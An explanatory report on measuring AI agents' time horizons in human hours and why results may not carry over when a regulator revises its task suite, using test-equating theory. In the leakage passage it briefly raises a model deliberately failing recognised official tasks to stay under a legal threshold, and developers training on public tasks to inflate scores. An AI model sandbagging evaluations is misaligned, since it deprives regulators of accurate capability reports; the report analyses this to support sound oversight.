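# Comparing AI time-horizon results across versions of a regulatory task suite

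## What is a time horizon, and why would a regulator have to change the tasks?

A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability in human working time. (An AI agent is an AI model plus the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps unaided.) An agent with a two-hour time horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Researchers sometimes also quote an 80% horizon, but the term means the 50% horizon unless another percentage is stated.

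METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The paper put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and that of its o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes. Between those models, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth has since sped up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

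Hours are a familiar unit, so it is tempting to use them as a legal threshold. A law could attach a duty to every AI model whose time horizon reaches some number of hours. The regulator would then need a set of tasks, called a task suite, to measure time horizons, and would have to keep replacing the tasks in it. A given result would need to mean the same thing on the old and new versions of the suite, but the measurement method does not guarantee this.

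### How METR measures a horizon

Measuring a time horizon starts with timing people on the tasks. The original suite had 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take people seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average.

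A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's David Rein says in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that METR chose the geometric mean because some people take far longer than others, and it did not want the slowest to dominate. When a task has no usable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in the larger suite METR used in early 2026.

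The agent then attempts the same tasks with the same instructions. The original study ran each task about eight times, and METR later used six runs per task. Software marks every run as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures, separately for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

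Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the task's human time (already known from the human attempts), and h is the agent's time horizon. The slope β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50% whatever the slope, so the horizon h is the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the agent's record.

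Suppose a hypothetical agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2 so that each doubling of task length counts as one. A 1-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so the bracket is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Since σ(1.2) is 0.77, the agent should complete 77% of attempts at such tasks. A 16-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the bracket is −1.2 and the agent should succeed 23% of the time. Because success declines slowly as tasks get longer, the agent reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 48 minutes, a fifth of its horizon. This is in line with Kwa and colleagues' study, in which real agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A law that specified a number of hours but not a success percentage would therefore leave the threshold uncertain by about that factor.

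### Whose hours, and hours of what

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty, not the agent's running time, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may therefore never run for 16 hours. Stringing short tasks together does not make a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work.

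A time horizon also depends on which people are timed on the tasks, so a statute would have to specify who they are. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' results were in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who knows the field but not the project.

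### The same formula in test theory

The curve comes out of educational testing. Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical methods that estimate how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are, both together, from who passed what. Its simplest member is the one-parameter or Rasch model. It places every test-taker and every question on one scale and makes success depend on the gap between them:

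log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. A gap of zero means a 50% chance of passing, a gap of 1.2 logits in the test-taker's favour means 77%, and the same gap the other way means 23%.

METR's formula is the same one with the bracket multiplied out, so the agent's ability is β log h and the task's difficulty is β log t. With time measured in hours, the invented agent has an ability of 1.2 logits, a 1-hour task has a difficulty of 0, and a 16-hour task has a difficulty of 2.4.

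The match is exact only if all agents share one slope, but METR fits a slope for each, so two agents' curves can cross. For example, a second agent with a horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 1.2 would complete 87% of 1-hour tasks, against the first agent's 77%, but only 5% of 16-hour tasks, against 23%. Which agent is more capable then depends on the length of the task, so there is no single ranking by ability. Nguyen and Fithian find that a shared slope better predicts results on tasks held out of the fit, by nearly every measure they tried, which confirms an earlier finding in a METR research note. This makes a decent case for treating the horizon as a Rasch-type measure, and a regulator who wanted one line for all agents would have a further reason to prefer the shared slope.

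A larger difference is that a Rasch analysis estimates task difficulties from the test-takers' passes and failures, whereas METR, as Kwa and colleagues note, takes them directly from the human times. The formula therefore treats any two tasks with the same human time as equally hard for an AI, which they plainly are not. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the formula predicts that it will pass about half its runs on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR, it passes about a third of these tasks every time, fails another third every time, and is inconsistent only on the rest. With six runs per task, an even chance on each run would mean passing all six on only one task in 64. The 50% is mostly an average over tasks that this agent passes reliably and tasks that it cannot do, so it depends on which tasks the suite contains.

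### Why the tasks cannot stay the same

A task suite becomes less useful as models improve. Estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time requires failures as well as passes, so once an agent passes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks. METR reached that point in the spring of 2026. On May 8, it added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." That suite, version 1.1, had tasks of up to 30 hours, but few long ones.

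Measurements had already become less certain before that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Although she works at METR, Cotra (2026) did not take this figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because very long tasks were scarce and their human completion times were more often guesses. Choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less.

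Researchers outside METR had the same problem with another suite, which tests what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the suite's 37 benchmarks. To get a rough estimate anyway, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* adds ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumes that the model fails all of them. That may be acceptable in a research post, but a regulator could hardly defend a finding based on invented failures.

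The remedy is to add longer tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came with tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and with more open-ended ones. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. At that rate, a suite with good coverage up to four times the best model's horizon would last only about seven months before models reached that limit.

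A regulator with a single fixed threshold could tolerate some of this. If the threshold were 40 hours, the suite would need many tasks of around 40 hours, and a model that passed all of them would be over the threshold whether its true horizon was 100 hours or 1,000. The regulator would need longer tasks if the law had several tiers, or if the legislature raised the threshold as AI improved. Two other reasons for replacing tasks apply even if the threshold never changes.

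One reason to change the tasks is leakage. Once a task is public, developers can train on it or on similar tasks, and a pass no longer shows a general ability. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this is feasible with METR's suite, because the HCAST paper describes each task and gives its estimated length. HCAST supplies most of the suite's tasks longer than a minute. Many of the tasks lasting a few hours were cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. The post does not document a case of this. METR keeps some tasks private and runs open models on them only through hosting companies that retain no data. Under a law, developers would probably be tempted to lower their scores instead, since a developer near the legal threshold gains from a low score, and a model that recognises the official tasks could learn to fail them.

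The other reason to change the tasks is that some are faulty. A task with a broken scoring program counts as a failure for every agent, and a task with a loophole counts as a pass for any agent that finds it. In version 1.1, METR removed flawed tasks as well as adding longer ones (*METR Time Horizons*). Human times can be faulty too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to include people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, and every horizon rose by 28 to 47%. If a regulator made that correction between two versions, a model's measured horizon would rise from 30 hours to around 40, even though neither the model nor the tasks had changed.

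### A legal line in hours

Suppose a statute required an outside safety review before the release of any AI model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours or more. The regulator would run each new model on the current version of the suite, fit the curve, and compare the resulting time horizon, h, with 40 hours.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills with the EU's AI Act and other frameworks up to June 2026, lists no such threshold. Those laws and bills set their scope by training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), the cost of that computing, or the developer's revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, does the same, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

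| Law or bill | Status | What brings a model or developer within it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted 2024 | 10^23 operations for basic duties; 10^25, or designation by the European AI Office, for the heaviest |
| California S.B. 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and at least $100 million in computing |
| California S.B. 53 | Signed 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and developer revenue of at least $500 million a year |
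| New York RAISE Act | Signed 2025 | Same as S.B. 53 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Bill | Same as S.B. 53 |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Bill | Over $5 million in computing for the model and over $100 million across the developer's models in 12 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Over $100 million in computing and at least $500 million a year in revenue from the systems |

All of these measure what goes into a model, or the size of the company behind it. The usual complaint is that they miss capable models that were cheap to train. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised it when he vetoed S.B. 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. CSIS adds that efficiency gains could bring frontier capabilities to models below the threshold. A threshold set in hours would address the complaint, because it depends on what the model can do.

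The disadvantage of a time horizon is that it lacks a stable unit. It is defined only relative to a suite of tasks, and the suite has to change. By contrast, an arithmetic operation will be the same in 2030 as in 2026, and accountants can adjust dollars for inflation.

Suppose the regulatory threshold is 40 hours. One model scores 35 hours on the first version of the official suite, and a year later another scores 45 hours on the second version. The second model may be more capable. The new tasks may instead be easier for AI than old tasks of the same human length, in which case the first model might also have crossed the threshold if it had been tested on them. Or the second model may have been lucky. An agent with an even chance of passing each of ten 40-hour tasks will pass seven or more about one time in six. More tasks and more runs reduce the effect of luck, but they cannot separate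 a better model from an easier suite, because the model and the suite changed together.

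## If every version reports in human hours, why are the results not already comparable?

The argument for comparing results without adjustment is that a task's human time does not depend on the rest of the suite. A mark of 30 out of 50 in a school exam does depend on which 50 questions the examiners chose, so it means little on another paper. But a regulator can hire people to do a new task, find that it takes them 40 hours, and group it with the old 40-hour tasks before any AI model has tried it. Since an hour is the same length in both versions, the argument goes, a model should get the same horizon from both, apart from luck.

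There is decent evidence that human time works as a common scale. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the time human experts need strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. It suggested this is because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skills for any single step, and tasks that take people longer tend to have more steps. Nguyen and Fithian, who looked for weaknesses in the measure, agree that human time is a strong predictor across METR's software tasks as a whole. METR also wrote in its March 2026 note on modelling choices that letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from its human time seemed fairly unlikely to push results outside the existing confidence intervals. That is weaker support than it seems, because almost any shift a regulator would worry about could fit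 inside an interval like Claude Opus 4.6's, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### When two suites give the same hours

Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon by treating the suite as a sample from a larger population of tasks. For each human time t, let p(t) be an agent's average chance of success over all tasks of that length in the population. The agent's 50% horizon is the t at which p(t) equals one half. If the population changes, p(t) and the horizon can change, even if the agent is the same and the human times are correct.

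Two versions of a suite give an AI the same time horizon in human hours only if, at the task lengths that matter, the new tasks are on average as hard for AI as the old ones. The regulator cannot establish this by timing people, however carefully, because that only shows how hard the tasks are for people.

A small difference in difficulty can break the condition. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the success rate shifts the horizon by many hours. Suppose an agent has a 35-hour horizon on the first version and, as in the earlier example, a slope of 0.6 logits for each doubling of task length. If every new task is easier for AI than an old task of the same length by δ logits, the agent's horizon is multiplied by 2^(δ/0.6). A δ of only 0.22 raises the horizon from 35 hours to 45. The agent would then pass 55% of the new 35-hour tasks, compared with half of the old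 ones. The two results on either side of the 40-hour line at the end of the last section could therefore come from a single model, if the new tasks were easier by five percentage points.

Task sets can differ by far more than that. METR has measured horizons in fields outside software and found similar exponential growth but different absolute levels, and it expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In some fields, human time is a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found a low correlation between the two on tasks that involve understanding video, and that Mertens and colleagues later found that human time predicted little across a broad range of paid work.

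*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a more extreme comparison. OpenAI and Google have both published data on how long a task their models can handle in the companies' own work. Naam compared these figures with estimates for the same models on METR's scale, which were extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. At 80% success, the METR-scale estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These are not METR measurements, and some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Still, both sets of figures are in human hours, and that does not make them comparable. A fixed conversion factor would not make them comparable either, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did.

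A regulator's second version would resemble its first far more closely than a coding suite resembles a company's daily work, but it could still shift toward that kind of work a few tasks at a time. The original suite relied on tidy problems with automatic scoring. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. If a regulator retired ten-hour security contests because developers had trained on them, and replaced them with messier ten-hour research tasks, every model's horizon would probably fall.

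Two versions with the same average difficulty can still give different time horizons if task difficulty varies more in one of them. Moss (2026) notes in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and that at 80% success the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on a typical task of some length, but half the tasks of that length are 2 logits harder than typical and half are 2 logits easier. It passes 35% of the hard ones and 97% of the easy ones, which averages to 66%. An agent with a 50% chance on the typical task passes 12% and 88%, so its average is still 50%.

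Moss concludes that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. That may overstate the error, since METR fits its curve to the mixed results and the fitted slope should already account for part of the spread. But Moss is right that the horizons are too long, and this is a reason for a legislature to prefer a 50% threshold. An 80% threshold would shift whenever a revision made the tasks of a given length more varied, even if their average difficulty stayed the same.

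### The conversion curve

If hours do not fix difficulty for AI, the next thing to find out is how the two are related. METR's formula makes the relation a straight line, in which each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian checked this against METR's public results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They gave all the models one slope but let the line bend:

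log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the agent's ability, β is the shared slope, and f is the conversion curve, which turns human time into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian built f as a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end, and it cannot fall as tasks get longer. If f is a straight line, the equation is METR's formula with a shared slope, which they used as their baseline.

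All 26 AI models share the same curve, which is important to the design. METR had already tried giving each model its own spline, and that did no better than straight lines. A single model has too few results to reveal a bend reliably, but the pooled results can show that tasks of certain lengths are easier or harder for AI in general than a straight line would predict.

Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller version, which estimates a difficulty for each task:

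difficulty of a task = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

METR's tasks come in 79 families of similar tasks, and a whole family can be easier or harder than its human times suggest. The family effect captures this, and the task effect captures whatever is peculiar to one task. Both average zero over all tasks. The fuller version also accounts for repeated runs tending to end the same way. If runs were independent, an agent's runs on a task would all pass or all fail in about 60% of cases, but they did so in 83%. Ignoring this would mean counting six runs with the same result as six separate pieces of evidence, when the last five add little to the first.

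The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes. A model therefore needs much less extra ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look the same size on METR's chart. A model with a 15-minute horizon is also only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute horizon to succeed at tasks of any length that Nguyen and Fithian plotted.

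To check whether the bend was real, they tested the curves on tasks not used to fit them. They split the 79 families into five groups, fitted the curves on four, predicted the passes and failures in the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group. They kept each family whole so that a method couldn't score well by predicting near-copies of tasks it had been fitted on. They scored the predictions in four ways, two for the overall success probabilities and two for the placement of the 50% and 80% horizons, and calculated each score under three weightings of tasks and families. Both the simple spline and the fuller version beat the straight line on all twelve comparisons.

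The twelve-out-of-twelve result is weaker evidence than it sounds because every comparison uses the same runs. The improvement comes largely from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are on the flat stretch, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual models, the difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. All three methods give nearly the same curve for the strongest models, so a regulator with a 40-hour threshold could ignore this bend.

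The possibility of another flat stretch, among longer tasks, is harder to ignore. The first came from the tasks METR happened to have between 2 and 30 minutes, and it went unnoticed in the headline method because a straight line cannot show it. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) acknowledged that a flexible curve of this general kind would be better than the two-parameter one, but said it had not used one partly because it wanted methods people could easily understand. A regulator would have a similar reason to prefer a simple method, since a court has to be able to follow the calculation.

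Nguyen and Fithian warn that the roughly straight relation found so far may not continue past the longest tasks now available, which take up to 30 hours. They see no reason in advance why newly built, longer tasks should follow it, and they sketch a hypothetical curve that bends again beyond one day. Checks that assume a straight line would not catch such a bend.

The slope of the conversion curve near a legal threshold determines how many hours a small error adds to or subtracts from a result. In the earlier example, tasks that were 0.22 logits easier raised an agent's time horizon from 35 hours to 45. If the curve had only a quarter of its usual slope beyond a day, the same 0.22 logits would raise the horizon from 35 hours to 96. With four times the usual slope, they would raise it only to 37. If a regulator set its threshold where the curve is flat, models would cross it after trivial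 improvements or trivial changes to the tasks.

The fuller version also estimates each AI model's ability on the logit scale, before any conversion into hours. When rescaled to fit METR's chart, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the fuller version's own horizons do. A model's ability depends on how it does across all the tasks, so one flat stretch has little effect on it. METR's method seems to rank and space the models well by ability, but the hours it assigns them, which a statute would quote, are less reliable.

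A conversion curve also depends on the tasks used to produce it. If a regulator replaced a third of its suite, the new version would have a different curve, perhaps higher or lower, or with bends in other places, so 40 hours on the new version would correspond to a different ability than 40 hours on the old one.

### How well anyone knows the human times

The hours themselves are also rough for many tasks. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a person who wrote one of the tasks in METR's suite reports that METR's data gives 18 hours for the easy version of that task and 10 hours for the hard version. At least one of those numbers must be wrong, and both versions are in the range where a regulator's threshold might fall.

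Human times also depend on who attempts the tasks. METR notes that the contractors who attempt its software tasks have more experience than those who attempt its machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. If more experienced people work faster, an hour of software work in the suite represents more work than an hour of cybersecurity. A revision that replaced some tasks of one kind with tasks of the other would then slightly change how much work an hour represents, even if every time was measured accurately.

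METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. In a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November 2026, ErnestScribbler, whose correction for failed human attempts came up in the last section, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the doubling time. The confidence intervals on horizons grew only 14% wider, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation.

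The first two results differ so much because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose 20 tasks lie near an agent's horizon, and the human time for each is off by a factor of 2.3, too high or too low at random. Their geometric mean will typically be off by only about 20%. If all 20 are off in the same direction, the mean is off by the full factor of 2.3, and adding more tasks does not reduce the error. This could happen if the regulator hired slower contractors than the law's drafters had in mind, or if one expert guessed the times of all the longest tasks and always guessed low.

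An error of this kind hardly affects the doubling time. Suppose three successive models, four months apart, have horizons of 5, 10 and 20 hours. If every human time should have been 2.3 times longer, the horizons become 11.5, 23 and 46 hours, and they still double every four months. On a logarithmic chart, the line moves up without getting steeper.

This is reassuring for anyone who wants to know how fast AI is improving, which METR built the measure to show. But whether a safety review is due depends on whether one model's horizon is above or below 40 hours, so the regulator needs the level, which is less robust than the rate of improvement. If the measurement is off by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a model measured at 40 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, an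 error that large would put the best models over the 40-hour line about four months too early or too late.

Errors in the human times affect comparisons between versions only where those errors differ. The legislature presumably chose 40 hours after looking at the results of real models on the first version. If that version's human times were all too short, the error was already present when the legislature chose the number. As long as every later version repeated it, the same models would fall on the same side of the line, even though the law's hours would not be true hours. But nobody can count on repeating an unknown error. A new version means new tasks, timed by new people or estimated by new experts, and their errors need not match the old ones. ErnestScribbler's figures suggest that the difference in error between versions could easily exceed the gap between 35 and 45 hours.

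Even the doubling time could be biased, because the people who complete the hardest tasks may be more skilled than those who complete the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without further data from METR. Suppose ordinary professionals set the times for the 1-hour tasks, but only exceptional people finish the 16-hour tasks, in half the time an ordinary professional would need. A model whose time horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 has doubled it four times by the official times, but five times in an ordinary professional's hours, from 1 to 32. If that took 16 months, the true doubling time is 3.2 months rather than 4.

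For a regulator, this bias would get worse with each revision, because each revision adds longer tasks. Tasks labelled 40 hours on a later version might take a typical professional 80 hours. A model would then have to be more capable to reach 40 hours on the later version than on the earlier one, so the law would have loosened without being amended.

### What happened when METR changed its own suite

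METR has revised its suite twice in public, so there is some evidence on what a revision does in practice.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, the tasks used to measure the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. In late January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR also removed some flawed tasks, so it must have added more than 58, making at least a quarter of the tasks in version 1.1 new.

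For version 1.1, METR applied its original method to a larger suite, placing each new task on the curve at its human time, next to old tasks of the same length. It made no further adjustment for the change in tasks. However, METR has results on the 228 tasks for models as old as GPT-4, so its chart for version 1.1 compares old and new models on the same suite. It also keeps the original version's horizons in a separate series. A reader who stays within one series avoids most of the comparability problem. The regulator in the earlier example cannot do this, because it has a 35-hour result from one version and a 45-hour result from another.

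AI progress appeared much faster after the revision. On version 1.1, METR found that time horizons doubled about every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about every three months for those released in 2025 alone, compared with seven months in the original trend. METR had changed both the tasks and the years over which it drew the trend, so the new tasks may not explain the whole difference.

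Estimates made before the revision help separate the effect of the new tasks from the effect of looking at more recent models. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time on METR's suite at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024, and 135 days in 2025 up to August. Across 2024 and those months of 2025, the time horizon on the original tasks doubled about every 160 days, or a little over five months. So roughly half of the change from seven months to four comes from looking at more recent models. The rest could come from the new tasks or from models released after the August estimate, in the last months of 2025.

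The new tasks may well have contributed. Removing a task with a broken scoring program changes a weak agent's record little, because the agent would have failed the task anyway, but it removes an undeserved failure from a strong agent's record. Adding longer tasks also affects mainly the strong agents, since the weak ones fail them as expected. Both changes would alter the horizons of the newest models more than those of older ones, so a revision of this kind can change the slope of the trend as well as its level. Doubling times were robust when ErnestScribbler changed the human times of a given set of tasks, but that result therefore does not automatically carry over to a new set.

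The November 2026 update changed the enlarged suite again, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgment. Newsroom America, retelling an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

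| | Original suite (March 2025) | Version 1.1 (January 2026) | Update of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170, mostly of 8 hours or less | 228, up to 30 hours; flawed tasks removed | Much longer tasks and open-ended ones added |
| A leading model's horizon | o3: 110 minutes | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours | GPT-6 Astra: about a working week |
| Doubling time | About 7 months (models from 2019 on) | About 4 months (models of 2024 and 2025) | About 3.6 months |

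The three doubling times in the table cannot show by themselves how much AI progress has sped up, even though they look like one smooth acceleration from left to right. Each column has different tasks and models and covers a different span of years.

The November additions also make the human times harder to measure. Newsroom America describes the new tasks as *estimated* to take people far longer, and METR would have good reason to rely on estimates. Its timed tasks typically had about four human attempts each. Four attempts at an 80-hour task would take 320 hours of skilled work, so eight such tasks would take slightly more than the 2,529 hours recorded in the whole original study. A regulator with more money could do better, but it would also have to find people willing to spend two weeks on a test problem and wait for them to finish. It would often have to rely on an expert's guess for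 tasks of the length at which a legal threshold is likely to be set.

Open-ended tasks raise a further problem, because human time may be a poor guide to how hard they are for AI. Suppose a researcher needs 20 hours to design a useful evaluation. A model that fails this task every time may still pass most 20-hour programming tasks. If the regulator puts both kinds of task on one curve, the failures lower the model's horizon by an amount that depends on how many evaluation-design tasks the suite includes. If it leaves the open-ended tasks off the curve, the horizon covers only work that a program can check. Either choice is defensible, but switching from one to the other between versions would change the horizon of every model tested. The regulator may also come under pressure to switch. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who thinks much more work on such tasks is necessary, called METR's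 move towards them a welcome change.

A forecast made early in 2026 has already run into the comparison problem that a regulator would face. On January 14, two weeks before version 1.1 came out, Cotra predicted the longest horizon that any AI model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours. In November, the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, or around 40 hours. That appears to put progress at the upper edge of her range, but the suite had changed since her forecast. The best model in January, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours on a suite made up mostly of tasks of eight hours or less, while the November suite had far longer and partly different tasks. If the November tasks are somewhat easier for AI than January's would have been at the same length, GPT-6 Astra was comfortably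 inside her range, and if they are harder, it was outside. Finding out which is true would require running the same models on both sets of tasks, or finding tasks that the two sets share.

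## What must hold before scores from two different tests can be treated as the same?

Educational testing programmes routinely make both of these checks. The SAT, an American college admissions test, regularly gets new questions, but colleges still compare scores from different dates. In educational testing, a link is any rule for converting scores on one test into scores on another. Holland's *A Framework and History for Score Linking* divides links into prediction, scale alignment and equating.

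### Prediction, alignment and equating

A prediction is a best guess at one score from another. American schools, for example, use scores on the preliminary PSAT to predict how students will do on the SAT a year or so later. The same formula cannot be run backwards to predict PSAT scores from SAT scores, because unless the two tests agree perfectly, the best guess is closer to the average than the score it starts from.

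If a regulator converted a legal threshold from one version of a suite to another by predicting scores, the threshold would shift. Suppose a group of AI models has an average horizon of 10 hours on both versions, with the same spread and a correlation of 0.9 between versions, all calculated in doublings. A result of 40 hours is two doublings above the average, so the best guess for the other version is 1.8 doublings above it, or about 35 hours. Predicting the first version's result from 35 hours gives about 31 hours, nine hours below the original threshold, even though the two versions are equally hard.

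Scale alignment puts two tests on a common scale so that their results can be compared, but it doesn't make the tests interchangeable. The SAT's mathematics and verbal scores are aligned in this sense. A student can tell which subject went better, relative to other students, but can't convert a mathematics score into a verbal one. A regulator's problem is closer to comparing SAT scores with scores from a competing test, the ACT. Colleges do this with a table, and its makers built one edition from the results of more than 100,000 students who had taken both tests.

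The names for the weaker links are confusing. The psychometrician Robert Linn used "calibration" for linking tests that measure the same thing but differ in reliability or difficulty. Holland keeps the word for tests that differ only in reliability, such as a short and a long form. In item response theory, it means estimating the difficulty of the questions on one scale. Linn and Robert Mislevy used "statistical moderation" for linking tests of different subjects through a common measure. If longer tasks measure the same ability as shorter ones, calibration in Linn's sense describes a revised task suite fairly well.

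Equating is the strictest kind of link. Once two tests are equated, anyone can use their scores interchangeably for any purpose. In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, Moses (2025) describes the purpose of equating as correcting *unintended* differences in difficulty between forms that follow the same specification.

A regulator who replaces a leaked ten-hour task with a similar one faces a problem like the one the US Army had in the First World War, when it made five forms of its Alpha intelligence test to guard against coaching. The Army assigned questions to the forms at random, but one form still turned out harder than the rest. A regulator could likewise commission a large pool of tasks and divide it at random between versions. That would help with replacing leaked tasks but not with adding longer ones, which are meant to make the new version harder.

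### Five requirements

Holland lists five requirements for equating, which Holland and Neil Dorans had set out in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (2000):

- Both tests measure the same construct, meaning the same underlying ability.
- Both are equally reliable.
- The conversion from one test to the other is the exact reverse of the conversion back (symmetry).
- Test-takers have no reason to prefer one test to the other (equity).
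- The conversion comes out the same whichever group of test-takers supplied the data (population invariance).

Moses adds that testing conditions must match and that reliability should be high as well as equal. Psychometricians regard all these requirements as ideals, since no real pair of tests meets them perfectly. Adding longer tasks to a suite makes most of them hard to meet.

First, both versions must measure the same construct. A two-hour task and an 80-hour task may both be programming, but the longer one also requires an agent to keep to a plan, notice its own early mistakes and decide what is worth checking. If models are as good at these things as they are at short tasks, both versions measure one ability. If some developers train their models for long tasks and others do not, the versions measure different mixtures of abilities.

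Two versions of the suite will rarely be equally reliable, because the regulator adds long tasks to measure strong models more precisely. Suppose that near the 40-hour threshold, results are typically off by a factor of 2 on the old version and 1.25 on the new one. A model with a true horizon of 30 hours then has a 34% chance of measuring 40 hours or more on the old version, but only 10% on the new one. A model with a true horizon of 60 hours has a 28% chance of measuring below 40 hours on the old version and 3% on the new one.

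Equity then fails too. The developer of the 30-hour model would prefer to take the new version, and the developer of the 60-hour model the old one. Converting the hours does not help, because a conversion can correct for an easier suite but cannot reduce the noise in a result. The regulator can at least stop developers from choosing between versions by retiring the old one on the day the new one comes into force.

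Symmetry is the easiest requirement to meet. It rules out prediction, but any method that places both versions on one scale satisfies it.

Population invariance, which requires the same conversion to hold for every group of test takers, is more demanding. Mathematics makes up a quarter of the ACT's summed score but half of the SAT total used in one comparison, so the conversion between them differs for men and women and across ethnic groups. For AI models, the groups might be models from different developers or generations. If 40 hours on the new version equals 36 on the old for one developer's models but 46 for another's, any single conversion favours one of them.

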